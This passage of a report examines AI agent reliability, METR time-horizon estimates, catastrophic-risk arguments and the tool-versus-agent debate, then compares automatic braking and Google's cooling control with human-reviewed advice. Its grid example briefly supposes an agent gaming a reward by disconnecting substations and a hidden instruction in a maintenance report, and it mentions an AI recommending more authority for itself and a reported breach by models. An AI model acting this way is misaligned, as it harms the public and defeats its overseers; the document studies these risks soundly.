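Acting also produces information that can correct errors. An agent that runs a program may get an error message, and a delivery company can carry a trial load before the shop signs a contract. If a $50 trial revealed the true saving of $1,000, the agent in the first example would not switch, and the shop would lose $50 instead of $200.

Suppose the agent in the 100-step task notices and repairs 90% of its slips. This cuts the chance of a lasting mistake at each step from 1% to 0.1%, just as making a tenth as many slips would, and raises the chance of finishing from 37% to 90%. The remaining errors still compound, so over 1,000 steps the chance of finishing is again 37%.

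Repair works less well when some steps can't be undone. If the agent notices 90% of its errors but can't undo a fifth of those, it repairs 72% and finishes the task 76% of the time. It may also mistake correct steps for errors and spoil them. If it repairs 90% of its errors but spoils one in 200 correct steps, it finishes only 55% of the time.

An agent's own earlier errors can lead to new ones too. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had language models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many turns. They supplied the plan and all the necessary information, so a model could fail only in carrying out the plan. When they filled the history with wrong answers, the models made more mistakes on later turns, and this happened with larger models as well. Models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect.

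Agents have become better at recovering from failed actions. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent from 2023 and 32 by a later model. The earlier model tended to repeat actions that had not worked, while the later one adapted to its mistakes much more often. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information themselves. An agent that fixes code until its tests pass has a good chance of catching its mistakes, but one that sends money to the wrong account may get no sign of the error for weeks.

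### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The simple compounding formula assumes that every step is equally risky. METR's data on long tasks are the main evidence for and against this. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. That length is in human working time, and the agent may finish much faster.

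Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, would then be a half-life. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third as long, but Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

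Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis after a reanalysis fitted a more flexible curve:

probability of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the task's length in human time and s sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls with time when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the human figure was about 0.37. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a lower k makes long tasks easier than Ord's first model predicted and short ones less reliable:

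| Chance of success | Task length if k = 1 | Task length if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 hours | 89 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling failure rate after the first hour does not establish that an agent becomes safer as it works on a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all runs are on easy tasks with a constant 1% chance of failure in each hour, and the other half are on hard tasks with a constant 50% chance. About 26% of all runs fail in the first hour, but only 2.6% of the remaining runs fail in the sixth, because nearly all the runs on hard tasks have already failed.

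Zhao proves that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the kind of curve METR uses is consistent with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Most of the gaps Kwa and colleagues found between the two horizons are this wide.

Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these possibilities. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, four runs of a one-hour task should all succeed as often as a single run of a four-hour task of similar difficulty per hour. The horizon for four successes out of four should then be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6, so the failure rate rises as the task goes on, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

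This calculation still assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous result. The first 24 steps of each 48-step task were identical to a separate 24-step task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. The same drop appeared in three further experiments with new chains, one of them with a second model, gpt-oss-20b. That model got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when they were part of a 96-step task than when they were the whole task.

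Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop on the first model and about half of the drop on the second. Errors also became more frequent later in a run. If the second half of the 48-step task had been no more error-prone than the first, the share of runs with every step right would have been about 50 percentage points higher.

The experiments used small models doing arithmetic, without tools or test results to reveal their mistakes, so the rise may not occur in an agent that debugs a program. But they show that a company cannot safely infer the reliability of a long job from tests of the job's separate parts. Ord's constant rate is still a convenient first estimate near the 50% horizon, but it is a poor basis for promising 99% reliability.

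### How long the horizons are now

METR's estimates have grown quickly and become less precise. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR first published a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. METR then corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the 50% figure to about 12.0 hours (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

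The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. Metavert puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how human completion times were treated and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is another reason to doubt that each extra minute of human task time adds the same risk.

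Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the runs that METR had first scored as successes. An automatic check that triggered payments would have paid for those runs.

In November 2026, METR extended its tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remains exponential on some tasks, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

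Horizons may also be much shorter in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. One projection gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the projection converts scores on a different index into METR horizons and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, METR's tasks are self-contained with clear criteria for success, and gaps this large suggest that companies should measure an agent's performance on their own work before letting it act there.

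The refund agent needs to be right 99% of the time, and METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the others, but their current length can't be worked out from that rate. Ord reports that two curves fit the existing data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

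## Catastrophic risk and the dispute over connecting AI to action at all

A wrong refund costs the online shop a few hundred dollars, and the shop can learn from it. Some AI researchers worry about errors so large that nobody would get the chance to learn from them. Sienicki and Sienicki consider three such outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They examine what would have to happen between a model's output and a disaster of that size, but don't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

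### From one command to a catastrophe

Suppose an agent helps run a national electricity grid, and it issues a command to disconnect several major substations. The command could be wrong for quite different reasons:

| Source of the error | Example | Likely effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The agent trusts a broken sensor | Fewer errors |
| Misaligned aim | Training rewarded the agent for fewer recorded overloads, and a disconnected substation records none | Possibly more harm, because the agent pursues the wrong aim more effectively |
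| Attacker's instruction | Hidden text in a maintenance report orders the disconnection | Perhaps fewer successful tricks, but more harm from each one |

Whatever the reason, the command does nothing unless the agent has access to the switches. It also has to take effect before an operator can cancel it. The blackout then has to spread, or last long enough to do damage that nobody can repair.

Even that would be a national disaster, far short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that such a disaster threatens humanity's future only if efforts to stop it fail, the damage extends across a whole civilisation, and recovery fails too. They want separate evidence for each step, which seems right. Proof that an agent could black out a country would be weak evidence that the country couldn't restore its power.

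The steps may share causes, though. If three safeguards each fail independently in one emergency in 100, all three fail together once in a million emergencies. If all three depend on a backup power supply that fails once in 1,000 emergencies, they fail together about 1,000 times as often.

### Freedom to act and skill at acting

Sienicki and Sienicki separate how much autonomy an operator grants a system from how reliably the system uses it, much as Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability. An agent may have broad permissions and still perform poorly on long tasks. An operator can change permissions in minutes, but evidence of reliability takes much longer to collect.

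It may be impossible to collect enough evidence about catastrophic errors. Suppose each good decision by the grid agent saves $100 and a catastrophic one costs $10 billion. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in 100 million per decision. To be 95% confident of that from tests alone, the operator would need about 300 million independent trials without a catastrophe. If narrower permissions capped the loss at $1 million, the acceptable chance would rise to one in 10,000, and about 30,000 clean trials would be enough. Those trials still wouldn't account for an attacker who searches for a case the tests missed.

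This makes authority more important than accuracy when the possible loss is very large. People disagree about how far to cut it.

### Keeping AI as an adviser

Karnofsky (2012), who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, proposed building AI that takes no action itself. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* criticised a research institute that hoped to design a superintelligent agent with safe goals. He put the chance that such an agent would turn out badly above 90%, even if 100 experts had checked the theory behind it, because complex plans usually fail without feedback.

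His alternative, which he called tool AI, works like Google Maps. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and the alternatives so that a person can decide. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, so they could leave the execution out. A tool might misunderstand a question, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone about the answer.

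For the grid, this would mean a person could refuse to disconnect the substations, whether the advice resulted from a broken sensor, a badly chosen goal or an attack. This protection depends on the person having the time and knowledge to refuse. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, one reader pointed out that driving directions are easy to judge, while the most valuable advice from a very capable system would be large, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them.

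A navigation app controls no cars, but its directions can still cause trouble when everyone follows them. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, calls drivers "appendages" of the app and mentions Braess's paradox, in which an extra route makes everyone's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. An app then shows them a shortcut that joins the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. All 4,000 drivers take it, and each trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before. The app's advice is still correct for each driver, because anyone who switched back to a wide road would need 85 minutes.

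A tool whose advice people routinely accept has much of the influence of an agent. People can still stop following the advice, but this helps less when the first bad decision does the damage than when an error builds up over days.

Some of Karnofsky's critics argued that a tool would have to act in order to gather data. He replied that it could propose what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of proposal once those had proved to work. A system administrator in the comments described working the same way, first writing something that answers a question and then, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned to do this safely only through "long experience and many errors", and still got surprises.

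### Why people build agents anyway

Gwern, an independent writer, argues that tools will lose to agents because agents are both more useful and better at learning.

The argument about usefulness starts with speed. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. If the software needs a tenth of a second and the person ten seconds, removing the person makes the system about 100 times faster. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the software improves. People may also stop adding much. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human errors, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

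Gwern argues that a system learns more from data it chooses. Suppose a model needs to find the temperature at which a machine part fails, to within 0.1% of the possible range. It needs roughly 1,000 tests if the temperatures are random, but only ten if it can choose each one, because it can halve the remaining range every time. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, but it needed games against itself to go from professional to superhuman strength.

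Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act. This holds only if the agent can learn when not to act and then has enough time to make up for what it lost while learning, which is impossible if an error ends the experiment.

The learning argument is also weaker as a case for giving agents authority over live systems. A person can review ten proposed temperature tests. Nobody could approve every move in AlphaGo's practice games, but those moves had no effect outside the computer. A developer could let a grid agent practise in a simulation and then connect it to the real grid only as an adviser. This would work less well for skills that a simulation can't teach, such as dealing with people who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

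Gwern's argument has held up well as a forecast of what companies would build. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the commercial reason, that users want agents, and adds that training AI systems to be effective tends to make them behave more like agents anyway. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to arrive as a collection of services instead of a single goal-directed agent. But services can take actions too, and a company can chain them together.

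Advice may lead to action even without competition. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal. The AI itself is one of its owner's most effective resources, so the best plan may be to let it act, in which case an honest AI would recommend giving itself more authority.

An organisation that keeps its AI as an adviser gives up speed and will face competitors that let theirs act, though this doesn't make agents safe. Karnofsky had heard a similar objection, that people would build agents to win a race for power. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories of safe goals, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair answer for a superintelligence that a few groups might build, but it is hard to apply to thousands of companies that each remove one approval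 step.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has tried to make the adviser more trustworthy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI" that estimates what is true without preferring any outcome. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, breaks agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. It aims to build an intelligent system with limited goals and affordances.

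The 2025 paper treats any preference built into a model as a step towards having goals. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but one that weights one class twice as heavily does. By this standard, the 99-to-1 ratio behind the refund agent's threshold is a preference. The shop can keep that ratio out of the model by putting it in ordinary code that people can read and change.

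*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal case for this design. The predictor's training differs from a chatbot's in two main ways. The data distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", so the model learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards the model for what happens after it answers, so it has no incentive to steer events. Separate code handles any actions, and a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much.

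This guardrail limits how much an action can multiply the odds of harm, whereas the bound that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024 limited the probability of harm itself. If the guardrail allows the odds to triple at most, it blocks an action that raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about 10. But it allows an action that raises the risk from 50% to 70%, which multiplies them by only about 2.3. Because the guardrail permits larger increases in risk when harm is already likely, as in an emergency, an operator may want an absolute limit as well.

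The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The researchers group possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal one. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

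The inequality is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many answers, and training does not encourage this. The argument is plausible, but the example figures are invented and the paper measures neither quantity. It also specifies what the data labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully ruled out that a model might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

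The theorem covers only misaligned aims. It does not cover deliberate misuse, malicious queries, agents built on top of the predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. In the grid example, it would apply to the agent with the wrong aim but not to the broken sensor or the hidden instruction.

Honest advice can also change the outcome it predicts. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, but if the system forecasts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there and keep it afloat. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit. This is better than hiding the choice inside a model, but whoever writes the criteria may decide whether the bank survives.

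By 2026, the project was no longer mainly about keeping AI away from action. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the predictor as an ideal guardrail that can block other AI systems' actions, and describes agentic extensions as current research. Once the predictor can block a command to the grid, its errors have direct effects. For example, a false alarm could stop operators from disconnecting a line that is about to catch fire. LawZero also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true of predictions, a separate check still takes time and sometimes stops a good action.

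In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that language models continue whatever story their context has set up and cannot stop to reconsider when the plan becomes absurd. They use this to explain incidents that many people took as signs of hidden goals, including a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. If they are right, training that removes hidden goals would not prevent such incidents. Limiting which systems the models can reach would help under either explanation.

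### Refusing to build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) accept some AI action but oppose agents that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They describe five levels of control a model can have over a program. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program; at the third, it picks functions and their inputs; at the fourth, it decides whether to continue; and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

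Mitchell and colleagues' best argument is that nobody can list in advance what an agent that writes its own programs might do. An operator can review a fixed set of tools and decide which ones need approval, although Waghmare and Sufi's registry shows how hard even that is. An agent that writes its own programs has no fixed set, and one of those programs might override human control. Mitchell and colleagues also describe how harm can spread after an attacker hijacks an agent. Stolen confidential data can damage the user's finances or reputation and help the attacker find more people to attack.

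They concede that autonomy has benefits. An agent could help a blind person navigate busy staircases, or treat customers more consistently than a tired employee would. But they conclude that risks to people rise as users hand over more control, and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance. They based this on a review of the benefits and risks described in research, product marketing, surveys and news reports. Their conclusion is a reasoned judgement, because they did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

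The level of control is also a poor guide to how much authority an agent has, since an agent with one fixed tool for disconnecting substations could black out a country. And a ban on all self-written code would make programming agents less reliable, because they could no longer test their own work. The proposal's effect therefore depends largely on what "beyond predefined constraints" means. If the constraints allow code in a sealed environment with narrow credentials, the proposal has few drawbacks and removes some of the worst possibilities. Otherwise, it would rule out ordinary programming tools that many companies already use.

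Keeping a person involved does not by itself make an agent below the top level safe, either. Mitchell and colleagues say the balance of risk and benefit depends on how the person is involved, and they list misplaced trust among the things that make harm worse.

### Containing the effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) look for protection mainly outside the AI system. They expect capable models to keep improving and to stay widely available, which makes it risky to rely on every developer to build them safely. They therefore favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. For the grid, resilience could mean manual controls, spare equipment and regions that can disconnect from a failing neighbour. These would help against a broken sensor, a misaligned agent, an attacker or a storm.

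They also give more weight to the harm of withholding action than the other proposals do. They object to bans on legal advice from AI and to resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. A warning to brake, like a fraud warning that reaches a clerk the next morning, may come too late. If self-driving cars prevent deaths, delaying them means more people die, although those people are harder to identify than the victims of a software error.

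Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this comparison understates the changes superintelligence may bring. A more immediate problem is that slow adoption delays the first serious error but does not slow its spread. A utility may take years to approve and install an agent, which gives everyone time to prepare, but after that the agent acts at the speed of software.

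*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* imagines such a spread in July 2028. A bug takes down a major internet provider, and many companies' agents automatically rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and the utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. The story is fiction and doesn't indicate how likely such a disaster is, but it shows how one could occur even when every agent does its job.

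Human approval might not have prevented it, because each decision looks sensible to the organisation making it. People following the same advice might have made the same choices more slowly, which could have given someone time to notice the pattern. The article suggests that AI companies test how different models interact and publish the results, and that agents carry a universal ID so people can trace the agents' actions.

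Defences also have to keep working during the failure they are meant for. Sienicki and Sienicki note that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. If the agent normally restarts the grid and staff no longer practise doing it by hand, they may be unable to use the manual controls when the agent fails.

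## The same prediction as advice and as automatic action

The closest real comparisons between advising people and acting automatically come from emergency braking, data-centre cooling, house buying and benefit fraud detection. In each, similar predictions have sometimes informed a person's decision and sometimes triggered an action directly. A clean test would randomly send one model's outputs to either a person or a machine. None of these cases does that, though the braking studies, which cover millions of cars, come closest.

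### Collision warnings and automatic braking

Many cars use cameras or radar to predict whether they are about to hit the vehicle ahead. A warning system flashes a light, beeps or shakes the seat, and leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver hasn't responded.

In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, Cicchino (2017) measured police-reported crashes per insured vehicle year in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. For most systems, she compared cars with the optional equipment to cars of the same model without it, adjusting for other influences on crash risk. She also compared Volvos that had a standard low-speed system, which braked at up to 19 mph without first warning the driver, with other luxury cars.

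| Change in crash rate | Warning only | Low-speed braking, no warning | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits the vehicle ahead | −27% | −43% | −50% |
| Car hits the vehicle ahead, with injuries | −20% | −45% | −56% |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | −13% | −12% | +20% |

Automatic braking therefore prevented more crashes than warnings did, but other drivers ran into the braking cars more often. This is probably because the driver behind has less time to react when a car brakes harder or later than its own driver would have.

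Every rear-end crash has a car in front and a car behind, so both effects matter once every car has the equipment. If the two effects are real and independent, a fleet with warnings and braking would have 0.50 × 1.20 = 60% as many rear-end crashes as before. A fleet with warnings alone would have 0.73 × 0.87, or about 64%. Braking would lose most of its advantage in the number of crashes, but it would probably still prevent more injuries, because it slows the car even when it can't avoid the crash.

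The comparison between warning and braking is weaker than the comparison of each with no system. The warning-only cars came from Fiat Chrysler, Honda, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, and the braking cars from Acura, Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo. Some of the gap between 27% and 50% could therefore reflect differences between makes. Cicchino did the research at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The institute's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) adds that nearly all the cars also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead and may have prevented some crashes.

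In a later study, *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking*, Cicchino (2018) removed the difference in makes by using only General Motors models that offered both systems as options. Warnings cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 17%, and warnings with braking cut them by 43%. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 30% and 64%.

Even here, the two systems did not make quite the same prediction. The warning-only cars had a camera that could detect vehicles up to 60 metres away and worked above 25 mph. The braking cars had radar, sometimes with a camera, which reached about 110 metres and worked at very low speeds. They also had adaptive cruise control. The braking group had only 236 relevant crashes, so the true figure behind the 43% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 57%. People who pay extra for safety equipment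 may also drive differently from those who don't.

In another study of General Motors cars, Cicchino found that a parking sensor and a rear camera together cut reversing crashes by 42%. In cars that also braked automatically, the reduction was 78%.

### What the larger studies add

Carmakers and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), pool their data in a partnership called PARTS. Its studies are far larger than Cicchino's, though the carmakers have an interest in the results. In *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues combined equipment records for 47 million vehicles with crash reports from 13 states. They estimated that warnings alone cut front-to-rear crashes by 16%, while warnings with automatic braking cut them by 49%.

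Few newer cars have warnings without automatic braking, so the partnership can no longer compare the two. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) instead found that the crash reduction from automatic braking rose from 46% to 52% over successive model years. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found reductions of 49% for all front-to-rear crashes and 42% for fatal or serious ones.

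These studies can't show whether automatic braking leads to more crashes from behind, because the researchers don't know how far each car travelled and use the number of times it was hit from behind as a measure of time on the road. Suppose cars without automatic braking hit 100 vehicles for every 100 that hit them from behind, and cars with it hit 51. The method then gives a reduction of 49%. But if automatic braking also makes a car 20% more likely to be hit from behind, the same ratio would result from hitting 61 vehicles and being hit by 120, and the true reduction would be 39%. PARTS defends the measure by citing comparisons based on miles travelled. Cicchino's studies avoid the problem by using insured time, and their estimates of 50% and 43% suggest that any exaggeration is modest.

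The lane-keeping results also favour action over advice, though the effects are much smaller. Lane departure warnings alone had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left the road, but systems that also steered the car back cut these crashes by 5%. Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, writes that a warning may fail because many drivers who drift out of their lane are asleep or otherwise unable to respond, and because drivers switch warnings off. Among cars with lane warnings but no automatic steering, only 57% had the warning on when they arrived at a dealership, while 93% of cars with automatic emergency braking had it on.

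Automatic action still depends on good detection. In the latest PARTS study, automatic braking reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 8.5%, although an earlier IIHS study of systems that recognise pedestrians found a 27% reduction. Mueller notes that such systems can perform poorly in the dark.

More automation doesn't always help, either. IIHS found no crash reduction beyond that of ordinary crash-avoidance features from systems that steer and control speed continuously under a driver's supervision. These systems may encourage drivers to stop paying attention. Emergency braking avoids much of this problem because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver in charge the rest of the time. Waymo's driverless taxis, which don't need a passenger to supervise them, had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

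### When the car brakes for nothing

A false activation is an automatic action triggered by a prediction of something that isn't there. In a car, a false warning briefly annoys the driver, but false automatic braking can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent.

NHTSA has investigated false automatic braking in vehicles from several makers. Its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. The agency reviewed 347 reports, including 24 that involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality, though the same document also lists the number of deaths as zero. Daimler said most false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about 5 mph. In October 2025, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis to assess how often the braking occurs and how dangerous it is.

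Evidence in the file suggests that engineers can reduce false braking a good deal. Daimler offered three versions of its own Detroit Assurance system, all with similar failure rates. A fourth system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims on trucks of the same model and year.

Two investigations of Honda cars show a similar pattern of many complaints but fewer crashes. For CR-Vs and Accords, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to false braking. Honda suggested that some customers didn't understand the system's limits. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers about 295,000 Insights and Passports and lists 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries.

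By a rough calculation, automatic braking prevents far more crashes than those three. General Motors cars without either system hit a vehicle ahead about 5.9 times per 1,000 insured years. If braking prevents 43% of those crashes and warnings prevent 17%, braking prevents about 1.5 more crashes than warnings per 1,000 cars each year, or around 450 a year among 295,000 cars. Even if drivers reported only one false-braking crash in 20, the three reports would imply about 60 crashes.

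However, complaint files miss some of the harm. When a car brakes hard for a real obstacle and the vehicle behind hits it, the driver has no reason to report a fault. If Cicchino's 20% increase is real, and other vehicles hit these cars about as often as these cars hit others, the same 295,000 cars would be in about 350 extra crashes a year. Correct braking might cause many more crashes than false braking. This makes the unexplained 20% more important than the complaint totals, and the large PARTS studies can't settle it.

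Unlike these cases, the Tesla case concerned cruise control. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry into about 695,000 cars that slowed suddenly while Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or Traffic Aware Cruise Control was on. Reports covered about 25,900 vehicles, more than 70 times the number of reports in the Daimler case, yet the agency identified no collisions. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the slowdown with the accelerator. Complaints to the agency fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated danger, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

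So the number of false activations is a poor measure of harm, which depends more on how hard a vehicle brakes and whether its driver can override it. The new US braking standard, described in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), is due to apply from September 2029, though NHTSA wants to extend the deadline to 2031. It includes two track tests for false activation, which can catch a system that brakes for common harmless objects but can't measure errors that occur once in thousands of miles. Complaints will probably remain the main source of information about those errors.

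### Google's cooling system

Google moved from advice to automatic action in a more controlled setting. In 2016, it and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to use less energy for cooling data centres. Staff checked each recommendation and carried it out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

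The staff had asked for the change. They had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The automatic system acts every five minutes, which would be tedious for a person.

In each cycle, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It picks the combination it predicts will use the least energy while staying within safety limits. The local control system then checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

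Google used eight safeguards, which apply at different stages:

- Before acting, the system estimates its uncertainty about each possible action and drops those with low confidence. Two layers of checks, one in the cloud and one at the data centre, then test the chosen action against the safety limits.
- During operation, the system monitors itself continuously for breaches of those limits, and the cloud software stays in constant contact with the equipment.
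- If something goes wrong, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and a smooth transfer prevents sudden changes. Conventional rules stand ready as a backup, and staff can override the AI at any time.

Removing low-confidence actions applies the action threshold directly. With billions of possible settings, the system can reject those with uncertain predictions and still usually find one that is nearly as good. This should also reduce the optimizer's curse.

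Google also restricted the range of operating conditions the AI could use. Gamble and Gao say this traded some energy savings for safety and reliability, and that the company planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

At the launch of automatic control, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. After nine months, the saving was around 30%. Both savings came under automatic control, so the increase doesn't measure the benefit of moving from advice to action. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to more data, since the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. They give no comparable figure for the recommendation system, so the size of the gain from removing the human step is unknown.

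The figures are also the company's own and date from 2018. They are plausible because Google could compare predictions with energy meters every few minutes, but the account omits how often the AI broke a limit or staff took over. The account is good evidence that automatic control can work in a building with good sensors and tested backup rules, but much weaker evidence about the size of the benefit.

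### Zillow Offers

The property company Zillow had long published estimates of home values before its Zillow Offers unit began buying, renovating and reselling homes. The estimates and the offers may not have come from the same model, so this comparison is looser than the one with cars.

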